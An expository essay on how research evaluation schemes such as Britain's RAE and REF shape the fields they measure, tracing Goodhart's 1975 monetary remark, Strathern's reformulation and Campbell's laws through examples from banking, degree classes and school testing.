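# How Research Evaluation and Its Classification Schemes Change the Fields They Measure: Goodhart's Law and Strathern's Reformulation

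## How research is scored, and where classification comes in

Governments, funding agencies and universities evaluate research mostly to decide who gets money, posts and promotion. Two remarks have framed much of the debate about the side effects. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. In 1997 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about audit in British universities, gave the idea its best-known wording: a measure that becomes a target is no longer a good measure. Both remarks concern scores, but evaluators have to classify a piece of research before they can score it. They must decide whether it is economics or business studies, a book or an article, a paper in a leading journal or in a minor one. This classification gets much less attention than the scoring.

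A measure, or indicator, is a number or grade that stands for something nobody observes directly, such as the quality of research. A measure becomes a target when someone attaches money, jobs or reputation to it. A historian who counts citations to trace how an idea travelled is using the count only as a measure, but the same count is also a target when it appears on a promotion form. A classification scheme is the set of categories (subjects, journal tiers, types of output) into which evaluators sort research before they score it.

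### Substitutes for quality

To judge a paper's quality, a specialist has to work through it. Specialists disagree, and some results take decades to show their worth. A ministry that must divide this year's research budget among a hundred and fifty universities cannot wait that long, so it uses measures it can collect now. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich economies, listed the usual ones in an April 2026 policy brief: publication counts, citation rates and journal impact factors, which assessors use as proxies for productivity and quality. Peer review, the judgement of other researchers, is also a proxy, since its grades record what a few readers thought of a paper in the time they had for it, though people tend to think of it as a direct measure of quality.

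The other substitutes record less than that, but they cost less to collect. A publication count measures only volume. A citation count measures how many later publications refer to a work for any reason, including to say that it is wrong. Both counts depend heavily on the field. *Review of the Research Excellence Framework* (Arnold, Simmonds and colleagues, 2018), an evidence report for the British government, notes that a chemist may publish many papers a year while a good mathematician may publish one in several years. It also notes that a good paper in a large field collects far more citations than an equally good paper in a small one, and that humanities scholars often write books, which the citation databases do not index. The usual remedy for differences in citation counts is field normalisation, which divides a paper's citations by the average for papers of the same field, year and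 type.

Journal standing is a less direct measure of a paper, since it reflects where the paper appeared. The best-known measure of standing is the journal impact factor, the average number of citations that a journal's items from the previous two years receive in a given year. If a journal published 100 items in 2023 and 2024 combined, and publications from 2025 cite those items 300 times, its impact factor for 2025 is 3. Because the figure is an average, it would be the same whether one item received all 300 citations or each item received three. Journal lists also rate journals, by sorting those in a field into ranked tiers. The ABS list, named after the Association of Business Schools, is important in Britain and has 4* as its top grade.

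### Two ways to run a national system

In a performance-based research funding system, a national government allocates research money to universities by judging research they have already done. Arnold and colleagues divide these systems into an assessment process for judging the research and a funding process for turning those judgements into grants. The money is institutional funding, which a university may spend as it likes. Project grants are separate and pay for future work that an applicant has proposed.

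*Performance-based research funding* (Banal-Estanol, Jofre-Bonet and colleagues, 2023) sets out the accepted conditions for a funding system to count as performance-based. The system must evaluate past research output or impact, base at least part of the funding on that evaluation, apply to organisations or their departments rather than individual researchers, and be national or regional. The United States has no such system under these conditions, because most states that use a formula reward teaching results such as course completion and degrees awarded.

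The systems that qualify differ mainly in how they judge research. Under peer review, panels of specialists read a selection of the work and grade it. Under an indicator-based system, an office counts publications, citations, doctorates or outside grants and puts the counts into a formula. The JRC, the European Commission's research service, also describes a mixed class in which panels consult the numbers but make the judgement themselves. *Performance-based research funding and its impacts on research performance* (Shin, Shim and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on eleven countries, distinguishes the same three designs.

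Banal-Estanol and colleagues summarise the drawbacks that earlier work found in each approach. Peer reviewers know their field and can weigh qualities that are hard to count, such as novelty, but they are expensive, small countries struggle to find enough of them, and critics say they judge conservatively and favour mainstream work. Indicators cost less and look objective, but the data are hard to assemble for single departments, and critics think that measures such as the impact factor put the humanities at a disadvantage.

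Some national evaluations do not affect funding. *A new typology of national research assessment systems* (Rushforth, Sivertsen and colleagues, 2025) compares thirteen countries from 2010 to 2024. It comes from a project of the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), whose *Next-generation research assessment* (2025) lists the four types of system the project included: indicator-based funding, peer review linked to funding, peer review meant to help organisations improve, and national evaluation of individual researchers. RoRI names Australia, Italy, New Zealand, Sweden, the Czech Republic and the United Kingdom among the countries now reforming their systems, so any list of which country uses which type dates quickly.

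Whether an evaluation system uses peer review or indicators affects how it needs to classify research. As Arnold and colleagues point out, an indicator-based system can start with individual researchers, whatever their field, and add up the results for a faculty or university. A peer-review system has to start by grouping work roughly by discipline, because its reviewers are specialists.

Indicators also depend on categories. Suppose a country funds universities by citations, and an article has twelve. Nobody reads the article to score it. The funding office checks whether its database covers the journal, and if it doesn't, the citations are not counted. If the formula normalises by field, someone has already assigned the article to one, and that field's average determines how much the twelve citations count. Arnold and colleagues report that some small countries have gone a long way towards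 national databases of research output, often because they needed to approve and rate journals in their own language that the commercial databases may leave out. Approving and rating journals is also a form of classification, and someone has to do it before anything is counted.

### The RAE and the REF

The British system is probably the oldest of its kind. According to Arnold and colleagues, it grew out of a dispute over cuts. In 1982 the University Grants Committee, which then distributed public money to universities, reduced research budgets very unevenly, by as much as 30 per cent in some places, and gave little explanation. The universities protested, and in 1986 the committee tried a more open way of being selective. Panels of peers graded research, and the committee moved part of the money towards the better grades. It repeated the exercise in 1989. These first two rounds were called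 the Research Selectivity Exercise, but later writers usually count them with the Research Assessment Exercise (RAE), which followed in 1992, 1996, 2001 and 2008. From 1992 the grades governed about 90 per cent of institutional research funding. The Research Excellence Framework (REF) replaced the RAE in 2014 and ran again in 2021. The next round is REF 2029.

Britain also ties more research funding to assessment results than its neighbours do. According to Arnold and colleagues, assessment directly determined the allocation of about 68 per cent of British universities' institutional research funding in the mid-2010s, compared with 10 per cent in Denmark and Sweden. Switzerland had no such system.

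The REF divides research into units of assessment, which are subject categories with their own expert panels. REF 2021 had 34 of them. Some match a familiar discipline, such as Physics, Philosophy or Law. Others combine several subjects. One covered communication, cultural and media studies together with library and information management, and another covered sport science together with leisure and tourism. REF 2021's *Guide to the REF results* (2022) reports that 157 institutions made 1,878 submissions, covering 185,594 outputs and the equivalent of 76,132 full-time staff. The panels judged each submission on its outputs (60 per cent of the result), its impact outside universities (25 per cent) and its research environment (15 per cent).

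Panels grade outputs for originality, significance and rigour. Four stars mean "world-leading", three "internationally excellent", two recognised internationally and one recognised nationally. Anything below that is unclassified. The geographical terms describe standards, so a study of a single English county can earn four stars. REF 2021's *Guidance on submissions* (2019) notes that "world-leading" denotes an absolute standard "in each unit of assessment". All 34 panels use the same wording, but each has to decide what it means in its own subject.

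### One article's journey

Consider a 2018 article on why small firms stay with one bank. Its author is an economist at a university with both an economics department and a business school.

REF 2021 assesses the article's quality only if the article is eligible. It must have appeared between January 2014 and December 2020. It must report research, which rules out most textbooks, and it cannot be a doctoral thesis. Because it is a journal article, the university must also, with some exceptions, have placed a copy in an open repository by a deadline. This last rule does not apply to books.

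The type of output also affects how it is counted. The guidance sorts outputs into seven broad types, from books and articles to exhibitions and digital artefacts, and forbids panels from treating any type as inherently better than another. An article counts as one output whether it has one author or twenty. A university may ask the panel to count a work of "extended scale and scope", typically something like a long monograph, as two outputs, with a supporting statement of up to 100 words.

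The university then assigns its staff to subject units, and their articles go with them. Our economist might go to Economics and Econometrics or to Business and Management Studies, regardless of their department. However, the research in a submission must relate mainly to the unit's published description. The REF team also compares the university's choices with national staffing records to look for significant anomalies, though it does not routinely ask for reasons.

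The choice of unit determines who reads the article and what other work they assess alongside it. It can also determine whether they see its citation counts, because only some panels use them. Stockhammer, Dammerer and Kapur (2017), in *The Research Excellence Framework 2014, Journal Ratings and the Marginalization of Heterodox Economics*, examined four units of the 2014 exercise (economics, business, politics and history) and found that only the economics panel had used citation counts. In that round, the article's citations would have been available to assessors in one unit but not the other, though the economics panel reported that citations had changed very few grades. A panel that doubts its own expertise on an output can also ask another panel for advice, and in 2021 panels did so for 6,340 outputs, or about 3.4 per cent.

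The rules for REF 2014 barred every panel from using impact factors, journal rankings or lists. But universities select which outputs the panels see, and Stockhammer and colleagues report that many consult journal lists when they do. In REF 2021, a unit had to submit 2.5 outputs for each full-time post, with at least one and at most five for any person. An article in a lower-tier journal may therefore never reach a panel.

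Suppose it gets there and earns four stars. Nobody publishes that grade. It disappears into a profile, the percentage of a submission at each star level. REF 2021's *Results and submissions* shows how this worked for economics at the University of Bristol, which entered 39 full-time-equivalent staff and therefore owed about 98 outputs. One article made up about 1 per cent of the outputs profile and 0.6 per cent of the whole. The panel placed 43.8 per cent of Bristol's outputs at four stars, along with 62.5 per cent of its impact and 37.5 per cent of its environment. The overall four-star share is the weighted sum:

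0.60 × 43.8 + 0.25 × 62.5 + 0.15 × 37.5 = 47.5

Rounding takes that to the published figure of 48 per cent.

Newspapers and universities can rank departments by averaging the stars in each profile over the whole submission, which gives Bristol 3.45 and the London School of Economics 3.71. In England, the results also affect quality-related funding, an annual research grant. The main part of this grant depends on the volume of research, its quality and a cost weight for the subject, so the subject category enters the calculation a second time. After the 2014 exercise, four-star work carried four times the weight of three-star work, and anything lower earned nothing.

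The star grade is now a target, and the funding bodies knew this when they wrote the rules. In their 2019 guidance, they say that the REF aims to assess research "without distorting the activity that it measures", apart from providing a general stimulus to do better. They also list the roles that a government review led by the economist Nicholas Stern had found the exercise to play, including creating a strong performance incentive for universities and individual researchers.

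## Goodhart's law: what it said about money

Goodhart was writing about the money supply. In 1975 he was an adviser at the Bank of England and wanted to explain why its new approach to managing money had gone badly.

Central banks in the early 1970s wanted to bring inflation down, but they could not set prices. Economists had found that the amount of money people and companies held moved fairly steadily with nominal income, the cash value of what a country earns. If that relation held, a central bank could slow inflation by slowing the growth of money. Goodhart (2025) recalls in *Goodhart's law*, an encyclopedia entry, that each country naturally targeted the measure of the money supply whose relation with nominal income had been most stable until then. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down.

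Statisticians published several measures of the money supply because nobody could say exactly which assets were money. Goodhart and Crockett, in *The importance of money* (1970), a Bank of England study, defined money by its use in making payments, but conceded that this drew no clear line in practice. A company can pay a bill from its current account, but it may also be able to write a cheque against a savings deposit or an agreed overdraft. They added that the set of assets people accept as payment had changed before and could change again. In Britain, the narrow measure, M1, consisted mainly of cash and current accounts. The broad measure, M3, also included deposits that earned interest, among them the large sums that companies placed with banks for fixed periods.

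### Britain after 1971

Until 1971 the authorities capped bank lending, and the main high-street banks agreed among themselves what interest to pay. Competition and Credit Control, a reform introduced that September, ended both arrangements. In a memoir of the reform, also titled *Competition and Credit Control*, Goodhart (2014) quotes advice he drafted in February 1971. He wanted the Bank of England to concentrate on M1 because he expected customers to move large and unpredictable sums into M3 once banks could compete for deposits, for reasons that had little to do with the wider economy. One objection he listed to this proposal was that M3 was "currently hallowed as the 'official index'". The Bank did not switch to M1.

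In *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* (1974), Hacche fitted equations to data from late 1963 to the third quarter of 1971 and used them to forecast the next ten quarters. He assumed that the money people want to hold depends on real income, prices and interest rates, and that people close a fixed share of any gap between desired and actual holdings each quarter. The test was lenient because each forecast started from the true figure for the quarter before. Even so, the M3 equation predicted too little growth in nine quarters out of ten, and in eight of them the error was more than twice the equation's usual error. The M1 equation missed by that much only twice. Over the whole period M1 grew by about 20 per cent and M3 by about 75 per cent.

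Hacche mostly blamed the reform. The high-street banks had started bidding for large deposits, so companies had a new reason to hold them. At times the banks bid so high that a company could borrow from one bank at, say, 10 per cent and deposit the money at 10.5 per cent. Bankers called this round tripping. It added the same sum to bank lending and to M3, although the company had bought nothing. In 2014 Goodhart still thought that much of the rise in M3 had been artificial in this sense.

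Economists who stressed the role of money disputed that M3 had stopped being informative. They blamed its earlier surge for British inflation, which peaked at more than 25 per cent in the mid-1970s, so on their reading the surge was a valid sign of the inflation to come. Goodhart points to the first oil shock and to wage agreements that tied pay to prices, and he declines to say how much each contributed.

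### The corset

In December 1973 the Bank of England tried to stop the bidding with a scheme that Goodhart had devised. It was officially called the supplementary special deposits scheme, but a colleague named it the corset, because it was an external constraint that hid internal flab. The Bank set a growth limit for each bank's interest-bearing deposits, starting at 8 per cent over the first six months. A bank that exceeded the limit had to place between 5 and 50 per cent of the excess with the Bank of England, without interest. The corset was in force from December 1973 to February 1975, from late 1976 to August 1977, and for the two years up to June 1980.

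The Bank of England's *The supplementary special deposits scheme* (1982) explains how business moved out of the controlled category. The best-documented route was the bank bill. Normally a bank took a deposit from an investor and lent the money to a company. Under the corset it could instead guarantee the company's own promise to pay, which the investor then bought directly. The company still got its money, and the investor held something about as safe and as easy to sell as a large bank deposit, but there was no deposit for the Bank of England to count. Bills held outside the banks rose from £710 million in the third quarter of 1978 to nearly £2,700 million in the second quarter of 1980, then fell below £500 million after the corset ended.

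Other ways around the controls took even less effort. Banks could subtract some of their loans to discount houses, firms that dealt in short-term debt, from their controlled deposits, but only if the loans were not repayable on demand. A bank that redesignated a loan from "at call" to "not at call" lowered its controlled total without changing its lending to companies and households. The scheme exempted the smallest banks, which grew disproportionately fast during its last period. After Britain abolished exchange controls in October 1979, customers could also hold sterling deposits abroad. The Governor of the Bank of England asked British banks not to exploit this, but he could not bind foreign ones.

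By then the money supply was also a public target. In July 1976 the government announced that M3 should grow by 12 per cent over the financial year. That December it changed the target to a range of 9 to 13 per cent for sterling M3, which excluded deposits in foreign currencies. Sterling M3 also excluded bank bills, so a company that switched from a loan to a bill helped the government towards its target while borrowing as much as before.

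The Bank of England thought that the obvious fix, redrawing the category to include the bills, would have made things worse, because companies would have turned to kinds of credit that were harder to see, such as lending directly to each other. It doubted that any definition of money could stop people from developing close substitutes. While bills were the main way around the corset, analysts could estimate them, add them back and quote an "adjusted" sterling M3. But in the month after the corset ended, sterling M3 jumped by more than 5 per cent, and officials struggled to tell how much of this was new money and how much was old business returning to the banks.

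The corset had some effect, and the Bank judged that it had largely contained the growth of large deposits. It failed in other ways because the controllers had to define a deposit before they could limit deposits, and others could use the definition to see what to avoid. A university makes a similar move when it enters an economist under business rather than economics, since the research stays the same and only its category changes.

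### The sentence of 1975

Goodhart made his remark at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, before most of the evasion just described. He said that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". He later reprinted the paper as *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984).

*What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) stresses that by an observed regularity Goodhart meant a real pattern in past data that depends on the institutions of the time, not a coincidence. Steele's example is wedding rings. Ring sales in April may well predict weddings in June, and perhaps births a year or so later. But if a government restricted ring sales to slow population growth, couples would marry without rings and have children anyway. Similarly, a ministry may find that citation counts have tracked the judgements of expert panels. If nobody was rewarding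 citations when the data were collected, the ministry has learned only how citations behave under those conditions.

"Pressure" for control means that someone acts on one quantity to move another. Penalising banks for their deposits is pressure in this sense, but publishing M3 every month is not. "Tend to collapse" is weaker than the wording of many later versions, because Goodhart allowed for exceptions and did not say how fast the collapse would happen. In a variant that Hartmann, Huang and Schoenmaker (2018) quote in *The Changing Fortunes of Central Banking*, the word "tend" is missing and the regularity collapses whenever a government relies on it.

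On Goodhart's account, the relation between two quantities collapses. M3 was still an accurate total of deposits in 1973, but officials could no longer infer from it what they once had about income. This did not require cheating, since round tripping was an ordinary use of an overdraft. Goodhart's sentence does not establish whether the economy ended up worse off, which needs separate evidence.

In his encyclopedia entry, Goodhart calls the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation and had no deeper analysis behind it. Keith Hoskin, Marilyn Strathern and others later applied it in studies of accountability and universities.

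Most retellings leave out the entry's further point that authorities want to show they have met the targets they set. They may change their own conduct to do so, or overlook manipulation by the people they regulate. This is a problem for the usual remedy, closer supervision, because a ministry that has promised to raise its universities' share of the world's citations has little reason to question how the share went up.

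### What Lucas added

The American economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), supplied the analysis that Goodhart's remark lacked. His target was the large statistical models that governments used to compare policies. In simplified form, such a model is

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, e(t))

Here y is the state of the economy, x is policy, e is random disturbance and θ is a set of fixed numbers estimated from past data. To evaluate a policy, economists changed x, held θ constant and calculated the result. Lucas objected that θ summarises the decisions of households and firms, which depend partly on the policy they expect. A lasting change in x will therefore change θ.

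His first example is consumer spending, which can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose households spend 90 per cent of the income they expect to last. For twenty years nearly all pay rises are permanent, so economists observe that people spend 90p of each extra pound. The government, facing a slump, then sends every household a single payment of £100 and expects £90 of new spending. But households know the payment will not be repeated. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, £100 provides a lasting income of £5 a year, so they spend 90 per cent of that, or £4.50 a year. The economists had measured correctly, and the households are following the same rule as before. The 90p figure held only because nobody had been using one-off payments to steer spending.

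A model can therefore forecast well and still be useless for choosing a policy, because forecasting under an unchanged policy does not test whether θ would stay the same under a new one. Lucas was thinking mainly of the Phillips curve, a past association between higher inflation and lower unemployment. The models implied that a government could keep unemployment permanently lower by accepting permanently higher inflation, but Lucas thought this trade-off would disappear once people came to expect the inflation. He wrote that most of his argument was already implicit in earlier work by Milton Friedman, John Muth and Frank Knight.

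Goodhart's law is a warning about regularities in general, while Lucas explains why some fail, and his explanation suggests which ones might last. In the example, the rule about lasting income survives the new policy, so an economist who had modelled that rule would have predicted the £4.50. This is why Steele considers Goodhart's law the more pessimistic of the two. Goodhart thinks his law contains the core of the Lucas critique but is more general, because it also covers officials who change their own behaviour.

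### Were the shocks of 1973 and 1974 to blame?

The early 1970s were a poor time to test this law, because oil prices jumped, inflation rose sharply, property boomed and crashed, and interest rates swung widely. Statistical relations might have broken down in those years whatever central banks did. Goodhart accepts that the disturbances would have done some damage, but he argues that the breakdown was most extreme for the monetary totals that central banks had chosen as targets. A general shock should have affected the other totals about as much.

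Comparing the chosen monetary total with the others is the right kind of comparison, but Goodhart reports no figures for it. When a central bank picks the most stable of several past relations, some of that stability is due to chance and does not carry over into later years. The relation for the chosen total would therefore probably have weakened somewhat more than the rest even if nobody had tried to control that total.

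In Britain, the timing is evidence against the shocks as the cause, because Hacche's M3 equation was already failing badly in the last quarter of 1971, two years before the oil shock. The timing also fits poorly with the popular version of Goodhart's law, in which people distort a number because it has become a target. Britain had no published money target until 1976, and *The long road to 1981*, a history of British money targets, describes the authorities as very reluctant to take such targets seriously in the decade after 1968. The M3 equation broke down because the authorities changed the rules under which banks competed. That fits Lucas's argument very well, but it fits Goodhart's sentence only if "pressure for control purposes" includes a new system of control as well as a target. Other countries offered little more evidence in 1975, since West Germany had published its first money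 target only in late 1974.

Later work also suggests that the underlying relation may not have collapsed. Hacche found that allowing for the interest banks now paid on large deposits explained some, but not all, of his errors for M3. Taylor's *Financial Innovation, Inflation and the Stability of the Demand for Broad Money* used data from 1964 to 1985 and included the interest rate on new high-interest chequing accounts. Its equation for sterling M3 showed no sign of a break caused by the 1971 reform, and it forecast the years from 1981 to 1985 well. A stable relation may therefore have existed throughout, in a form that accounted for why people chose to hold money. It would have been of limited help to officials in 1971, because banks did not yet offer the accounts whose interest rate Taylor included.

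## Strathern's reformulation and how it differs from Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

Goodhart wrote about the relation between two quantities, money and national income. The sentence that most people now quote as Goodhart's law is about a single measure: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It comes from Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), which has nothing by Goodhart in its references. She took the idea from Keith Hoskin, an accounting scholar who published a chapter on the history of accountability in 1996.

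### From Hoskin to Strathern

In that chapter, *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, Hoskin stated Goodhart's law as the principle that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". He thought it inescapable because he saw it as a consequence of accountability itself. By accountability he meant that people answer for their work, and also that their duties are specified and the standards and targets for judging their performance are fixed in advance.

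Hoskin had changed Goodhart's remark considerably, dropping the statistical regularity and the word "tend" and adding "every". Strathern's wording is a little milder than Hoskin's, since a measure can cease to be good without becoming bad. It also implies that the measure was once good, so it does not apply to a score that never tracked quality.

Strathern's version has largely replaced Goodhart's. A glossary from FORRT, a group that promotes open scholarship, lists her sentence under Goodhart's name. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, note that people have interpreted the law so widely that the term's meaning may no longer be clear.

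### The upper second

Strathern's example was the British degree. Universities sort most honours degrees into four classes: first, upper second (2.1), lower second and third. She observed that the more people expect a 2.1, the less it distinguishes one student's performance from another's.

Once more than half of students get a 2.1 or better, the grade distinguishes between fewer of them as that share rises. If the share is p and an employer picks two students at random, the chance that only one has a 2.1 or better is 2p(1 − p). The grade therefore separates 50 per cent of pairs when half of students reach it, about 26 per cent when 85 per cent do, and only 4 per cent when 98 per cent do. *The good, the bad and the difference*, an opinion piece in Times Higher Education, reports several degree courses where more than 85 per cent of students got an upper second or a first.

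The result is the same whether examiners became more lenient or students learned more. The Office for Students, the regulator for England, compares increases in firsts and upper seconds with what students' entry qualifications would predict. *Why we should continue to measure 'grade inflation'* (2024), an article from the higher education think tank HEPI, objects that this resembles judging a hospital by how well its patients are when they arrive. A good university should add something that entry grades do not predict.

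If that is right, a 2.1 that nearly everyone gets may still be an accurate certificate. Similarly, most adults who take a driving test eventually pass, so the licence is useless for ranking drivers, but it still shows that the holder can drive to a certain standard. Strathern's sentence doesn't specify what purpose a measure should serve, and a 2.1 can still certify what graduates have achieved even if it is no help in selecting among them.

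Employers can also tell applicants apart by whether they got a first. If 30 per cent of students get one, this separates 42 per cent of pairs of students. The first may then become the new expectation.

### Description and demand

Strathern, following Hoskin, traced the problem to a merging of "is" and "ought". Suppose a department reports that 70 per cent of its students got at least a 2.1, up from 68 per cent the year before, and a manager then asks for 72 per cent next year. The statistic still describes the students' results, but it is now also a standard the department is supposed to meet. Strathern thought such targets were tempting because a countable increase looks like an improvement.

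In Hoskin's history, this merging and numerically marked written examinations together produced modern accountability. He dated its first expression in Britain to around 1800. Strathern therefore treated higher education as one of the places where audit began, as well as one of its recent targets.

The diagnosis explains why the people who supply a figure start to care about it, but it does not show that the figure becomes less accurate, because a department can also reach 72 per cent by teaching better. A doctor who records a patient's blood pressure and wants it to come down also combines a description with a goal, and the next reading is usually as reliable as the last. But a patient has little reason to falsify the reading and few ways to do it, whereas a university department sets and marks its own examinations.

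Strathern was writing during what the accounting scholar Michael Power had called the "audit explosion" in a 1994 pamphlet. In a later essay for Times Higher Education, Power described how formal checking, assessment and verification had grown since 1971 in nearly every area of social and economic life. He gave the example of Paul Preston, a colleague at the London School of Economics, who was due to spend the summer of 1996 reading RAE documents instead of doing research. The evaluation would have taken this time from his research even if the RAE's grades were accurate.

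Power's vocabulary spread well beyond accounting. Maltby rejects one of his terms in the title of *There is no such thing as audit society*, but grants that Power's paper was extraordinarily successful for an academic work about audit. Strathern's wider conclusions depend on Power's diagnosis of the age, but her famous sentence does not, since it involves only one measure and one target.

Strathern's wider conclusions were much stronger than her sentence about measures and targets. She argued that auditors in higher education look more at universities' arrangements for educating students than at the education itself, and that audit has "a life of its own that jeopardizes the life it audits". Showing that degree classes had become less informative would not be enough to establish that audit damages universities. Her later collection, *Audit Cultures* (2004), extends the subject to workplaces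 and public institutions, and considers the benefits of audit as well as the harms.

### Campbell's two laws

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, had included damage to the measured activity in his law. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), he wrote that the more a quantitative indicator is used for social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it will be to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to ...". Later writers call this Campbell's law, but Campbell counted two laws, one about the indicator and one about the activity.

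Police clearance rates, the share of recorded crimes that a force solves, show why Campbell separated the corruption of an indicator from the distortion of the process it measures. Officers can raise the rate by not recording a complaint until they have solved the case, which mostly spoils the statistic. But the rate also changed how courts punished people. Campbell cited fieldwork by the sociologist Jerome Skolnick, who found that a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to unsolved burglaries. Skolnick believed that some of these confessions were false.

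Campbell's clearest case came from schools in Texarkana, where private contractors gave extra teaching to children who had fallen behind. The contractors' pay depended on how much each pupil's test score rose. An outside evaluator found that the contractors were teaching the answers to questions from the final test. They replied that the agreed goal had been to improve scores on that test, which they had done.

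Campbell thought tests could be valuable indicators "under conditions of normal teaching aimed at general competence", but that once scores become the goal of teaching, they lose their value as indicators and distort the teaching. In Texarkana, a high score no longer showed that a child could read or do arithmetic, and the child had spent lessons memorising answers.

*Campbell's Law*, a later article, calls his examples "as numerous as they are compelling". Campbell himself was more cautious. He called his evidence "predominantly anecdotal" and at first limited the laws to the United States, though he then suggested that the problem might be universal. He noted that Soviet factories made only their heaviest products when planners judged output by weight. The examples show that both kinds of corruption happen, but Campbell picked them because something had gone wrong, so they don't show how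 often either kind occurs.

### Who came first

Campbell presented a version of this paper in Hungary in May 1974, the year before Goodhart spoke in Sydney. He had already warned in *Methods for the Experimenting Society*, written in 1971, that indicators are likely to "change in validity once they become foci of social decisionmaking". That paper circulated widely for two decades before a journal printed the original (Campbell, 1991). Campbell (1969) had also observed, in *Reforms as experiments*, that most administrators prefer to limit evaluations to outcomes they can control.

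Jerome Ravetz also came before Goodhart. In *Scientific Knowledge and Its Social Problems* (1971), he discussed how skilled people can pursue their own goals at the expense of an assigned task, especially when the task's real purpose is complex or subtle, but he did not turn this into a law. In 2018, Jeffery Rodamar argued in *Significance* that Campbell probably deserved priority over Goodhart. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, treats Campbell's and Goodhart's laws as independent discoveries, with Campbell's coming first.

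The dates support crediting Campbell with the idea that using a measure for decisions changes its validity. Strathern wrote something close to this in 1997. Goodhart made a different point, about statistical regularities, which does not appear in Campbell's 1971 paper.

| | What fails | Why | How certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodhart, 1975 | A statistical regularity, such as the link between money and income | Someone puts pressure on it for control | It will "tend to" collapse |
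| Strathern, 1997 | A measure, such as the 2.1 | A description has also become a demand | Always, as she words it |
| Campbell, 1976 | An indicator and the activity it monitors | Jobs, money and power depend on the indicator | More likely the more people use it for decisions |

Strathern's sentence can look like a special case of Goodhart's. A citation count indicates quality only while the two are correlated, and that correlation is a statistical regularity that can collapse. The 2.1 grade fits this reading less well. It may still reflect what students know, but it no longer distinguishes between them well because too many have it.

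### Three claims in one sentence

When people say that a target has ruined a measure, they may mean that researchers now behave differently (response), that the score is less informative (loss of information), or that the research is worse (harm). These often occur together, but each can occur without the other two, as some hypothetical cases show.

If a ministry announced that it would count only articles in an open repository, every department in the country might spend an afternoon uploading its old papers. Researchers would have changed what they do in response to the target, but the ranking of departments and the research itself would stay the same.

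Scores can lose information about quality even when researchers don't change their behaviour. For example, a database company moves a group of statisticians' papers from mathematics to medicine. One of these papers has twelve citations. In mathematics, where comparable papers average six, its normalised score was 2. In medicine, where they average 24, its score is 0.5. Equally good papers that stayed in mathematics still score 2, so the scores now track quality less well.

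Using a score can cause harm even when the score is accurate and researchers haven't adjusted their work to it. For example, a ministry might close the lowest-scoring department in each region, including the only group in the country studying a certain cattle disease. That would end research that was weak, but better than none.

These cases matter because people often take evidence for one claim as evidence for another. If a country's researchers publish twice as many papers after the government starts paying for papers, they have responded to the payments. That doesn't show that publication counts have become a worse guide to good research, or that the research has suffered. Strathern's sentence is only about a loss of information. Goodhart's remark is also about a loss of information, specifically information about whatever the controller hoped to infer or influence. Campbell's law covers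 the response, the loss of information and the harm, since he expected people to corrupt the indicator and the activity to suffer.

### Law, tendency or warning?

Taken literally, Strathern's sentence has no exceptions, so a single target that stayed a good measure would refute it. One candidate is the American cost-of-living index, which Campbell listed among the indicators already used in political decisions but thought relatively immune to distortion. He made a similar remark about the census, but the census is a weaker counterexample because hardly anyone had used it for political decisions until recently.

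Attention can even improve a measure. In his 1971 paper, Campbell wrote that officials who know others will scrutinise their records may keep them better, or more defensively and with more bias. To find out, he proposed that researchers visit half of the government agencies with regional headquarters in Chicago and copy their records. A year later, they would compare the quality of those records with that of records from unvisited agencies and from the visited agencies' offices in other regions. A visit does not turn a record into a target, but researchers could use the same design with money at stake.

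A comparable test for research scores would need a judgement of quality that does not depend on the score. Suppose a ministry starts paying universities for citations. Specialists who cannot see the citation counts grade papers from before and after the change, both from that country and from one that does not pay for citations. If Strathern is right, counts and grades should agree less after the change in the first country, without a similar fall in the second. If they agree as well as before in the first country, her sentence is false in that case, however much researchers have changed their habits.

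Even a fall in agreement would need careful interpretation, because a correlation depends on how much quality varies as well as on how large the errors in the score are. If the errors are unrelated to quality, the squared correlation is the variance of quality divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the errors. With a variance of 9 for quality and 3 for errors, it is 9/12, or 0.75. If the weaker departments then catch up and the variance of quality falls to 1, the squared correlation drops to 1/4, although the errors are no larger. As with the 2.1, the score distinguishes departments less well because they have become more alike, and the target may have caused the weaker ones to improve.

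Strathern did not specify how much has to depend on a measure for it to count as a target, or how quickly it should then fail. Defenders of her sentence can therefore always reply that a measure that still works was not really a target, or has not been one for long enough. If both replies are allowed, no evidence could count against the sentence, and it would no longer be a law in any useful sense.

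Campbell's wording is easier to test because it describes distortion as a matter of degree. If he is right, distortion should increase with the weight that decision-makers give an indicator. All else being equal, Britain should show more distortion than Denmark, where assessment has directed a much smaller share of research funding. The two countries also differ in method, since Britain relies on panels and Denmark has relied on publication counts, but comparing them could still produce evidence against Campbell's claim.

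Strathern's sentence needs much less support as a warning than as a claim that every target fails. A ministry that pays for citations only has to think failure likely enough to keep comparing citation counts with some judgement of quality that does not affect its payments.

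## Why a target stops being a good measure

Strathern's sentence describes an outcome without a mechanism. The usual explanation, applied to research scores, has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The score tracks quality imperfectly.
2. Someone attaches a reward to the score.
3. Some ways of raising the score do not raise quality.
4. Researchers differ in how far they use those ways.
5. Therefore the score becomes less informative about quality.

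As it stands, the argument is not valid. All four premises can be true while the score becomes more informative.

### Testing the premises

Hardly anyone disputes that research scores track quality imperfectly, but the argument does not need this premise. The economists Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, start with a score that is perfect until someone uses it. In their model, a person's score is

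x = η + mβγ

Here η is the score the person would get if nothing depended on it, which is what the evaluator wants to know. The reward rises by β for each extra point, γ is the person's gaming ability, and m is how easy the score is for anyone to manipulate. When β is zero, the score x equals η, but once β is positive, a high x may come from a high η or a high γ, and the evaluator cannot tell which.

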